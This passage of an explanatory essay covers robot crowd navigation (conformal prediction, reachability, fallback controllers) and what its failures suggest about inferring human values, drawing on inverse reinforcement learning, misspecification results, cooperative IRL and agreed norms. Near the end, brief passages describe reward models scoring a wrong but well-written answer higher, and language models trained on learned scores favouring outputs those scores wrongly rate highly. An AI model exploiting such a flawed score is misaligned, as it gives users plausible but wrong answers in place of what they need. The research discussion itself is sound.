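Confidence-aware prediction still needs a model of what people are trying to do. Conformal prediction needs only a predictor and a record of its past errors. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, explain the basic version. The designer collects n errors, sorts them from smallest to largest, and picks the one in position

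k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

where α is the share of misses the designer will accept. That error becomes the radius of a circle around each new predicted position. The guarantee is

P(the person is inside the circle) ≥ 1 − α

With 99 past errors and α = 0.1, k is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 0.7 m, the software draws circles with a radius of 0.7 m. A new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the first 90. This works for any predictor, since a bad one gets larger circles.

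*Safe-Ballbot* (2026) points out that the guarantee covers one moment of the forecast at a time. To cover all 12 positions of a standard forecast with 90% probability, a designer can allow each position a 0.83% chance of a miss, which is a twelfth of the 10% allowed overall. This makes the circles larger and requires at least 119 recorded cases. With only 99, no finite radius would guarantee that coverage.

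The coverage rate is also an average over similar cases, not a guarantee for a particular scene. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) states this limit for its own version. Suppose 90% of pedestrians are adults and 10% are children, and the circles contain the adults 98% of the time but the children only 18% of the time. The overall rate is still 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 18% = 90%, so the software would meet a 90% target while missing 82% of the children.

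### When new people differ from the recorded ones

The ranking argument requires exchangeability, which means that the old and new cases are equally likely in any order. A robot can break this condition by moving, because people respond to it. Huang and colleagues note that circles based on recordings of people without a robot may be the wrong size once a robot is present. Their software therefore makes a plan, simulates how people would react to it, recalculates the circles from the simulated errors, and plans again. The simulated people follow ORCA, so the accuracy of the circles depends on how well ORCA models the way people avoid a robot.

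*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same circularity. Changing the safety margins changes how everyone moves, which changes the errors used to set them. One remedy is to limit how much the errors can shift from one update to the next and enlarge the margins by that amount.

Adaptive versions adjust the radius as the errors come in. A simple rule is

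new radius = old radius + γ × (miss − α)

where miss is 1 if the person was outside the circle and 0 if she was inside. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.1 m, each miss adds 9 cm and each success removes 1 cm, so the radius settles where about one forecast in ten misses.

With this method, new cases no longer have to resemble the old ones, but the guarantee now applies only to the long-run average. If a running child needs a circle 0.45 m larger than the current one, she has to be outside the predicted circle five times before the software makes it large enough. The software also detects each miss late, because it can't check a three-second forecast until three seconds have passed.

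*Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025) used adaptive circles to train a simulated robot, GenSafeNav. When a fifth of the simulated people could move at up to 2 m/s, the robot's success rate fell by 9 or 10 percentage points, depending on the predictor. The success rates of other learned planners fell by 13 to 19 points.

Li, Guo and Li (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*, replaced the circles with ellipses. Forecasts often miss more in one direction than another, and a circle has to grow in every direction to cover the largest errors. These are the shares of runs that ended in a collision, with 20 simulated people in a 12 m square:

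| Simulated crowd | GenSafeNav | Ellipses | Social force model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similar to the training crowd | 2.7% | 2.2% | 21% |
| Fast walkers crossing the robot's route | 27% | 21% | 17% |
| People merging into one stream | 20% | 13% | 20% |
| Three-quarters of people speeding up partway | 30% | 24% | 42% |

The ellipses helped in all three unfamiliar crowds, while taking up 60% less floor than the circles. But the robot using them still collided about 6 to 11 times as often there as in the familiar crowd. (Li and colleagues also changed the training to put more weight on the worst runs, which accounts for part of the improvement.)

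The regions were supposed to contain people 90% of the time. For predictions a quarter of a second ahead in the crossing crowd, the circles averaged 77% and the ellipses 81%. Ten seconds into the runs, the circles had fallen to 52%. They recovered to 91% after 20 seconds, but GenSafeNav took less than 19 seconds on average to get across. Li and colleagues had also capped the size of the regions, so the long-run guarantee no longer strictly applied.

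### What to do with a very large region

Without a cap, the regions can grow until the planner finds no way through. In *CoCoNav*, Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier planner that adapts its regions this way. Most of the earlier planner's runs timed out against an oncoming flow of eight simulated people, and it took 102 seconds to cross an area that their own system crossed in 39.

CoCoNav separates planning from checking. The planner treats overlap with a region as a penalty, so it always produces a path. A second program checks that the path stays out of every region. If it doesn't, the program checks several simple alternatives, such as holding still, slowing down, and braking in a straight line or a turn. If none passes, the robot brakes and the software records that it found no certified option.

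Guo and colleagues prove a limit on how often the robot comes too close to someone:

share of steps too close ≤ δ + r + share of steps with an untracked person or no certified option

Here δ is the accepted share of misses, and r shrinks towards zero as the robot keeps running. The last term weakens the guarantee by counting some steps as possible violations. These are steps where the detector misses a child, for example, or where the regions are so large that they rule out every option.

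In simulations with 4 to 12 people, CoCoNav reached its goal in at least 80% of runs and collided in at most 10%. Each setting had only ten runs, so 10% is one collision. Twelve people in a 10 m square is also a sparse crowd, at 0.12 per square metre.

### Preparing for the worst case

A designer who doesn't trust any forecast can plan for everything a person is physically able to do. The person's reachable set contains every position they could reach by a given time. If they can move at up to 2 m/s in any direction, the set is a disc whose radius grows by 2 m each second, so after three seconds it is 12 m across.

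No robot can stay out of such a disc for long, because the person could walk into the robot even if it stood still. A more realistic rule is that the robot must be able to stop before anyone could touch it. Suppose it drives at 0.3 m/s, reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 2 m/s². It needs 0.35 seconds to stop and travels 8 cm in that time, while a person could cover 70 cm, so it can drive at that speed only if nobody is within 78 cm.

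If people stand at random and all bodies are discs with a radius of 0.3 m, this is true 23% of the time at 0.3 people per square metre and less than 1% of the time at 1 person per square metre. The robot would spend almost the whole lunch hour standing still in the cafeteria, which is a stricter form of the freezing robot problem.

Fisac and colleagues apply worst-case analysis to the robot and probabilities to the person. They calculate in advance how far wind and the quadcopter's dynamics could push it off its planned path, and add that margin to every plan. The margin stays small because engineers know much more about a quadcopter's limits than about a pedestrian's plans. When β is low, the forecast for the person also becomes closer to a worst-case one, because it spreads over more of the places the person could reach. *Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection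 in Highway Driving* (2023) combines the two approaches in a similar way for cars.

### Detecting an unfamiliar situation

The methods above check forecasts against what people do. Before any forecast fails, software can also check whether the current situation resembles its training data. This check matters most for learned planners. According to *Stranger Danger! Identifying and Avoiding Unpredictable Pedestrians in RL-based Social Robot Navigation* (2024), researchers usually test these planners on the same kind of simulated pedestrian they trained them on, and report only average results.

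*Learning Social Navigation from Demonstrations with Conditional Neural Processes* (2022) uses two neural networks to detect unfamiliar situations. The first has random weights that never change. The second is trained to reproduce the first one's outputs on situations from the training data, so their outputs are similar in familiar situations but differ in unfamiliar ones. When the difference is large, a controller based on the social force model takes over until the situation looks familiar again.

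This detector receives the positions of the pedestrians and the robot's goal, but not how fast anyone is moving. It would not flag a child running past at a distance where adults often walk. It would also miss the walker heading for the noticeboard, because her position is not unusual.

A correct alarm helps only if the fallback performs better than the planner it replaces. In Li and colleagues' tests, a robot using the social force model, one possible fallback, collided less often than one using the learned planners when fast walkers crossed its route, but it reached its goal in only 2% of runs. When people sped up partway, it collided more often than a robot using GenSafeNav or the version with ellipses. Designers should test the fallback in the situations that trigger the alarm.

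Switching from the learned planner to the fallback can be dangerous too. Suppose the learned planner is passing a woman on the left and the fallback would pass her on the right. A sudden switch makes the robot swerve across her path, and averaging the two commands sends it straight at her.

Some evidence suggests that fallbacks can work. The survey *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (2021) describes a robot that switched to a safe recovery behaviour when its camera images looked unfamiliar. It had fewer collisions than the baseline and finished faster. The survey also mentions handing control to a human operator. In *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024), a planner trained to imitate people got much worse in unfamiliar social situations. A hybrid of that planner and a conventional one performed about as well in those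 situations as the conventional one alone.

### Slowing down, speaking and asking

A robot that is unsure of its forecast can also take fewer risks. *Intent-Aware Pedestrian Prediction for Adaptive Crowd Navigation* (2020) uses the confidence of its forecasts to adjust how much risk the robot accepts. The simplest way to reduce risk is to slow down. In the corridor encounter from the first section, a robot moving at 2.8 m/s has 1.15 seconds before it meets the pedestrian, and slowing to 0.33 m/s would give it about 3 seconds. A robot already moving at 0.33 m/s gains only 0.8 seconds by stopping, enough to see the pedestrian take one more step.

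Slowing down can also confuse people. The family at the airport couldn't tell whether the cleaning robot was giving way or stuck. An announcement such as "I'm waiting, please go ahead" might have made this clear, provided the robot then kept waiting.

The studies above didn't test speech, but the lobby example gives a rough idea of how much asking a question would help. Suppose the robot asks the woman whether she is going to exit A, and it ends up with the right answer 90% of the time, whichever exit she wants. A "yes" multiplies the odds for A against B by 9. Each straight step multiplies them by 2.7, so the answer provides as much evidence as a little more than two steps. Those steps take just over a second, while a question and answer might take three seconds, during which she walks 3.6 m. The robot would therefore do better to keep watching if it only needs to tell which of the two exits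 she wants.

Asking is more useful when the robot can't find out by watching. If the woman could be heading for either exit A or the noticeboard, the robot would know which as soon as she said, "I'm just going to read the notices." But in a noisy crowd, several people might think the robot was talking to them. Deaf people or visitors who don't speak the language might not answer at all, so a robot shouldn't treat silence as permission to go ahead.

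Asking a question works well when a person is standing still, because the software has no walking motion to interpret and the robot has time to wait for a reply. At the airport café, the cleaning robot would have learned more by asking "Are you in the queue?" than it could have from a better trajectory forecast.

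## What do these failures suggest about learning human values from behaviour?

Pedestrian-prediction software explains a person's movements by combining a goal with a model of how people pursue goals. Value inference, or estimating what people want or approve of from what they do, choose or say, has the same structure. The observer sees only the behaviour and must decide how much of it reflects what the person wants and how much reflects her mistakes. Getting this wrong often has no consequences if the software only forecasts her next step, but it usually does if a machine is supposed to help her.

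### A child in front of a robot

Suppose a girl stands in front of a robot in a shopping mall. Four times in a row, the robot moves to one side to go round her and she moves to the same side. She may want to block it, as some children in the Osaka mall did. She may be moving at random. Or she may be trying to get past and doing it badly, like two adults in a corridor who keep dodging the same way.

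Let r be the value she places on being in the robot's way. With two sides to choose from, the noisy-rational model gives

P(she picks the robot's side) = exp(βr) ÷ (exp(βr) + 1)

| Explanation | r | β | Chance of picking the robot's side | Chance of doing so four times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| She wants to block it and is good at it | +1 | 2 | 88% | 60% |
| She moves at random | any | 0 | 50% | 6% |
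| She wants to get past and is bad at it | −1 | −2 | 88% | 60% |

The model normally requires β to be zero or more. A negative β means the person reliably picks the worse action, which crudely describes bad timing. Only the product βr enters the formula, so reversing both signs leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged. Four observed steps make blocking about ten times as likely as random movement, but even four hundred wouldn't distinguish blocking from a failed attempt to get past.

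A robot can avoid hitting a woman without knowing whether she is trying to get past it or playing, because both explanations predict the same next step. To help her, it needs to know which is true. If she is trying to get past, it should stop and let her choose a side, and if she is playing, it might do better to call an attendant. Skalse and Abate (2024) make the same distinction in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Inferred preferences have to match a person's real intentions if the aim is to understand her, but not if the aim is to imitate her.

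An onlooker would probably settle the question by watching the girl's face or checking whether she walks on once the way is clear. These clues help only because the onlooker already assumes that children laugh when they enjoy themselves and walk on when they want to be somewhere else.

### Rewards that fit any behaviour

A reward function assigns a number to each thing that can happen. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) identifies all the reward functions for which a given way of behaving is the best possible. There are many, including one that is zero everywhere, because it scores all behaviour equally. Ng and Russell therefore chose the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This is a sensible way to break the tie, but it is an assumption the observer adds, not something learned from the behaviour.

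Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, leaves all the person's priorities the same. A less obvious case is potential shaping, which turns a reward R into

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the place she leaves, s′ is the place she reaches, and Φ is any number attached to each place. The discount rate γ is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. Suppose γ is 1, and Φ is 5 at a fountain and 0 everywhere else. A walker then gains 5 points for reaching the fountain and loses 5 for leaving it. Passing it doesn't change her total, so an observer can't tell her from someone who doesn't care about the fountain.

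Watching people in more varied situations can help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show that when people's behaviour is noisy-rational, an observer can resolve the ambiguity by watching them pursue the same reward under two discount rates or in sufficiently different environments. In the earlier example of the man on the bench, observations from a second hall could distinguish two sets of weights that fitted the first hall equally well.

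This remedy assumes that the observer knows how people turn wants into actions. It wouldn't help with the girl, because the two explanations that fit her behaviour would also predict the same actions in every other mall.

### Why simplicity doesn't pick the right explanation

Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this doesn't work here. Their argument goes as follows:

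1. Describe a person by a reward R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour. The planner includes all her biases and mistakes. A pair fits her behaviour π if p(R) = π.
2. Suppose the observer already knows π perfectly, including what she would do in situations that never arise. More watching can't add anything.
3. For any reward at all, some planner produces π. One such planner ignores the reward and always outputs π. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward.
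4. Now prefer simple pairs, where simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair.
5. Anyone who has a pair that fits can produce π by running p on R, which takes very little extra code. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than π itself.
6. Some absurd pairs are hardly more complex than π. In one, the person wants nothing and would behave this way regardless. In another, every action she takes is exactly what she wants at that moment. In a third, every action is exactly what she doesn't want, and she always picks the worst. Each of these takes only a few lines of code to build from π, so all three are among the simplest explanations.
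7. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward in any pair gives another pair that fits and is about equally simple. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

The remaining step is that a sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but present it as a conjecture. A sensible explanation has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The explanation also has to specify what counts as a mistake, and people disagree about that between and within cultures, and even contradict their own earlier answers.

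If the conjecture is right, even a small difference in complexity matters, because under the usual simplicity rule each extra bit of program halves an explanation's starting probability. An explanation 20 bits longer than another therefore starts out about a million times less likely. Further observation can't change that ratio, because all the explanations fit the behaviour perfectly.

The observer therefore needs assumptions about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and connect the need for them to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

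The result is limited because it depends on choosing a "reasonable" programming language, which nobody has defined precisely, and because designers don't search through every possible planner. Nearly all the methods in the earlier sections require β to be positive, which rules out the sign-reversed explanation. That assumption is usually good, although it would be wrong about a girl who was trying to get past. The theorem shows that successful value inference depends on knowledge from somewhere other than the behaviour, but it doesn't show that inference must fail.

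### Which wrong models still give the right reward

Every model of human behaviour is partly wrong, so it matters which errors spoil the inferred reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) analyses this for the standard models. A model in which people always act optimally tolerates no error, while the noisy-rational model tolerates much more. If the observer only needs a reward with the same best behaviour as the true one, the noisy-rational model works for anyone who, in each situation, takes the best action most often and every other action at least occasionally. That excludes the girl trying to get past, because her most common step is the wrong one.

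Sometimes the observer also needs to rank the worse options correctly, for example to pick the second-best route when the best is closed. The only error in the noisy-rational model that preserves this ranking is a wrong β, which rescales all the weights but leaves the trade-offs unchanged.

Other errors are more serious. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all ways of behaving identically, to 1. If the observer is wrong about the person's discount rate by any amount, the standard models can't guarantee a distance below 0.5, which the researchers consider very large.

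Potential shaping explains why. The bonuses cancel only at the discount rate they were designed for. If the observer assumes a rate of γ₁ and the person's real rate is γ₂, each arrival at s′ leaves over

(γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′)

An error of 0.01 multiplied by a Φ of 1,000 at the fountain gives 10 points per visit. If the person's real goal is worth 1 point, a machine acting on the inferred reward might spend its time taking her to the fountain.

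The same result holds if the observer is wrong about how the world responds to actions. A similar problem arises if the observer is wrong about what a person believes. If a man walks close in front of a robot because he thinks it can stop instantly, an observer who assumes the man knows its real braking distance will wrongly conclude that he accepts the risk.

These are worst-case results, and a learner biased towards small weights would be unlikely to put 1,000 points on a fountain. Skalse and Abate note that limiting the possible rewards may avoid the problem, as long as the true reward is still among them. This involves a trade-off for pedestrians, because a cost function with five named features leaves little scope for false rewards like the fountain's but also can't account for people avoiding a wet patch on the floor.

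### The more optimistic result

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) found in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, for any set of recorded actions on a continuous scale, a hypothetical person could behave almost exactly as the model assumes but have a real reward far from the inferred one. The squared error can be more than half the largest possible. However, such an error is unlikely to happen by accident, because the person would have to differ from the model at precisely the recorded actions.

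For more natural errors, they prove that

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × error in the human model

The error in the human model is the average divergence between the person's real action probabilities and the assumed ones. The proof requires a condition called strong log-concavity, and c measures how strongly it holds. If c is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.1, the squared error is at most 0.4, and halving the divergence halves this limit. Roughly, strong log-concavity means that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action more attractive. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that breaks this condition.

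They also tested the idea with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The software had to infer the pad's position from this behaviour. As the researchers mixed more of the players' real habits into the assumed model, the inferred position became more accurate, and no small error in the model caused a disastrous error in the inferred position.

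This is encouraging, but the software had to infer only one number, and the "real" human was a network trained to imitate the ten players. Skalse and Abate also object that the theory assumes a single reward fits the data best, which is often untrue, and that it measures error as the plain distance between two sets of numbers. By that measure, a tiny reward for reaching a door is close to a tiny penalty for reaching it, although the two lead to opposite behaviour.

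The two groups address different questions: what can be guaranteed, and what usually happens. For a cost function that describes walking with a few features, the average case seems the better guide. For a system that has to learn what people value in general, nobody knows whether the favourable conditions hold.

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found in simulations that assuming the wrong kind of irrationality did more harm than the irrationality itself. In one example, a person sees at most four steps ahead and walks to a small nearby reward because she can't see a larger one further off. Software that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the two rewards are about equally good, a mistake it would avoid if it accounted for how far she can see.

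### Options the person never had

A choice reveals a preference only in relation to the alternatives. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches her eye. She never notices a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she compared the two infers that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

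The same mistake could affect a wheelchair user on a narrow pavement. A kerb might force her to pass 0.5 m from a robot whose software assumes she could have chosen 1.5 m. If the software expects people who dislike closeness to pass this near 10% of the time, and people who don't mind it to do so 50% of the time, each pass multiplies its estimated odds that she doesn't mind by five. After three passes, those odds are 125 times higher, although her behaviour gave no evidence of her preference.

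Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in four simulated grids containing lava. A simulated person picked the best route available to her, and a robot inferred her reward from her choice using a wrong list of her available routes. They measured the loss as how much worse this robot then performed than one with the correct list.

| Robot's mistake about the person's options | Was the best route open to her? | Average loss |
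| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaves some out | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds some she doesn't have | Yes | −0.04 |
| Both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds some she doesn't have | No | 0.23 |
| Both | No | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so the error often did no harm. A few very large losses account for the high average in the last row. In these cases, the person took the least bad of several poor routes, but it was the worst route on the robot's list, so the robot inferred that she preferred long routes through lava. Freedman and colleagues suggest including more options rather than fewer in the robot's list, since this makes the worst kind of error less likely.

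Developers of language models, which produce text, can avoid part of this problem. They often train these models on people's choices between two answers, so the options are known. They fit a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score, to the rule

P(A chosen over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

This is the noisy-rational model with two options. When A is one point ahead of the other option, the model predicts that people choose A 73% of the time, the same figure as for a straight step in the lobby.

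But people can overlook errors in an answer, just as the shopper overlooked the peanuts. Suppose answer A is correct, answer B is wrong but better written, and 60% of raters choose B because they can't check the facts. The reward model learns to score B higher by ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or 0.41 points. With a million more ratings from the same kind of people, it would estimate this gap more precisely but still score B higher.

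### Detecting a want that isn't on the list

In the previous section, a robot used a low β as a sign that none of its listed goals explained a pedestrian's path. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to inferring what people want a robot to do. A robot arm carried a cup across a table, and people pushed the arm when they didn't like how it moved.

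The software compares the effort of each push with the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the features it knows about:

β = k ÷ (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the person's push, u* is the smallest sufficient one, and k and λ are constants. Suppose the robot's model includes only the cup's height above the table. If the person presses down with a force of 5 units and 4.9 would have been enough, the difference of squares is about 1. If she twists the cup upright with the same force and accidentally changes its height by an amount that 1 unit would have produced, the difference is 24. The estimated β is then about 24 times lower, which suggests that she wanted something other than a change in height.

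In a study with 12 people, participants sometimes corrected something the robot had no feature for. In those cases, a robot using this method ended up closer to the behaviour they had been asked to teach than one with a fixed β, and participants reported less unintended learning. When the robot did have the right feature, the two versions performed about equally well. The method only keeps the robot from learning a wrong preference; it doesn't discover the one the person was trying to teach.

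It also has the same limitation as the lobby software with the unlisted noticeboard. In another test, Bobu and colleagues asked people to guide the arm so that the cup stayed away from their bodies. The robot had no feature for this, but it did have one for avoiding a laptop, and some of the paths happened to avoid the laptop too. From one such path, the software inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Other participants' paths went straight over the laptop, and combining all 12 paths lowered the software's confidence.

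### Which pedestrian failures carry over

The problem of a missing goal carries over most directly, because Bobu and colleagues reproduced it when inferring what people wanted instead of where they were walking. A list of values is probably harder to complete than a list of destinations, because a designer can walk round a lobby and look for noticeboards but has no comparable way to inspect everything people care about.

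Leaving people out of the data causes errors in both predicting behaviour and learning values, but the errors are easier to miss with values. A predictor that has never seen a child makes visible mistakes when one runs past. If nobody asks a group of people what they want, there is no failed forecast to reveal the omission. Suppose 80% of people want a robot to stay 0.5 m away and 20% want 1.5 m. The average is 0.7 m, which is too close for everyone in the second group, and if the sample leaves them out, it falls to 0.5 m. Hong and colleagues point out that reward learning doesn't settle whose reward to learn or how to combine different people's values.

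The observer's own effect on behaviour is harder to judge. A pedestrian who steps round a robot returns to her old route a few seconds later, but someone who consults a language model every day might gradually come to want different things, and her later choices would partly reflect its earlier answers. Pedestrian studies are weak evidence about such gradual changes because they rarely follow anyone for more than a few minutes. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a machine overrides people's preferences when it pushes them into situations where they act badly by their own standards. But an observer can apply this test only after separating what people want from the mistakes they make.

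Customs about which side to pass on show how a habit can look like a preference. Software that observes people in a Japanese corridor might learn a reward for keeping left. Most of those people presumably want only to avoid a collision and would keep right if everyone else did. The error does no harm until the software is used in Germany, where people tend to keep right, or has to judge whether a change of custom would make anyone worse off. To tell a custom from a preference, an observer needs to know what people would choose if others behaved differently, and recordings from one place rarely show this.

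Scores probably diverge more from what people want for language models than for pedestrian forecasts. Average displacement error (ADE) is a poor proxy for good driving because it leaves out details such as who arrives first. Training a language model to maximise a learned score also favours outputs that the score mistakenly rates highly, as training a robot on predicted ratings can.

### Where the comparison breaks down

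Many failures involving pedestrians have nothing to do with values. If a detector misses a child, the robot has no behaviour to interpret, and if a robot misreads a traffic light, its error is about an object rather than a person.

A robot that checks a person's position every 0.4 seconds can also test its forecasts of walking 9,000 times an hour, and confidence-aware prediction depends on these frequent checks. An inference about what someone values may never get such a test. If a machine recommends a career because it infers that a student values security, evidence of whether it was right may take ten years to appear, and even then any regret she feels could be due to bad luck.

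A robot in a quiet corridor can stop when it is unsure, which usually delays it by only a few seconds. Some AI systems can similarly decline to answer or wait for approval. But stopping doesn't undo a message they have already sent, and declining can do harm if someone urgently needs help.

The most hopeful difference is that the user of a language model can explain what she wants, and the model can ask if something is unclear, whereas the pedestrian in the lobby communicates almost entirely through her steps. The model's training text also contains a lot of descriptions of people's wants, mistakes and regrets, which could supply many of the shared assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer needs.

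However, speech doesn't remove the need for those assumptions, because what a person says is part of her behaviour and the theorem covers it too. "I want to get past" is evidence about her wants only if people mostly mean what they say. They mostly do, so this assumption is much safer than any rule about how they walk, but people also flatter, joke, and say what they think the listener expects. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions can change how people describe their own values.

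### Better models of human error

One response to these problems is to study human mistakes until the models are good enough. The strongest argument for this is that researchers can measure mistakes in experiments where they already know the goal. Bobu and colleagues told participants what to teach the robot, then recorded how they pushed it when it had the right feature and when it didn't. This gets around the theorem because the researchers supply the reward, so only the planner is unknown. Hong and colleagues' results suggest that each improvement in the model may also improve the inferred reward, so the work could be useful before anyone has a perfect theory of human behaviour.

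The results are hard to apply outside the experiment. A person's mistakes when steering a lunar lander may reveal little about her mistakes when choosing a job. In many important decisions, researchers can't assign the goal, and people disagree about whether the choice was a mistake.

### Staying uncertain and asking

Another response is to build machines that remain unsure about what people want and involve people in finding out. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) formulates this as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same payoff, but only the human knows the parameters θ that determine it, so both benefit when the human helps the robot learn θ.

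The example of the girl in the mall shows why such a robot would ask. Suppose the right response earns 1 point and the wrong one loses 1 point. If the robot's best guess about her is right with probability p, acting on it earns 2p − 1 points on average. If asking a question subtracts 0.2 points and always gets a truthful answer, asking earns 0.8 points. The robot should therefore ask whenever it is less than 90% sure. Asking follows from the shared payoff, so nobody has to program the robot to be polite or modest.

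This approach also lets people teach the robot. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found a much faster way to solve these games, which also let them drop the assumption that the human is perfectly rational. In the larger games they solved, the human acted in ways that taught the robot what she wanted, and the robot did better because it interpreted her actions as teaching. This is like legible motion, except that the person makes her intentions clear to the robot, as when a pedestrian takes an exaggerated step to the right to show which side she wants.

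But the robot can learn only the values of θ its designer included, and it still needs a model of how people act and answer. If its list contains only "block" and "get past", and the girl wants to see the robot's wheels, a yes-or-no question about blocking won't reveal that. The game also assumes that θ stays fixed and that the human knows it, which is doubtful for someone still making up her mind. Detecting poor fit, as Bobu and colleagues do, would help with the incomplete list but not with the undecided person.

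### Agreed norms instead of inferred preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems should follow norms that suit their social role and that the people affected have agreed on, instead of trying to satisfy preferences.

This could avoid much of the problem for the robot in the mall. Suppose shoppers, parents and the mall's managers agree that a robot must stop for a child, not touch her, and leave her a clear way past. The robot can follow this rule whether the girl is blocking it, wandering about, or trying to get past. Anyone can read the rule, check whether the robot obeyed it, and argue for changing it, which is hard to do with the weights of a neural network. People missing from the recordings can also have a say. For example, a wheelchair user can ask for a wider passage without having to pass the robot many times for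 it to learn her preferences.

Norms also suit cases where people disagree, because people can accept a rule about who gives way even if they have different views of what robots are for or want different things from them. Relying on a rule that people have openly agreed on avoids mistaking crowding or habit for approval, which could happen if a robot learned a reward from hotel guests squeezing past each other.

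However, somebody has to decide who takes part in the agreement, and children and passers-by are easy to leave out. Rules also conflict, so a hospital robot carrying an emergency drug may have to choose between giving way and arriving in time. Robots that follow norms also still need to infer intentions. If a robot must leave the way clear for anyone who wants to pass, it has to work out who wants to pass. The airport cleaning robot stopped when it met a mother and child, but it still got in their way.
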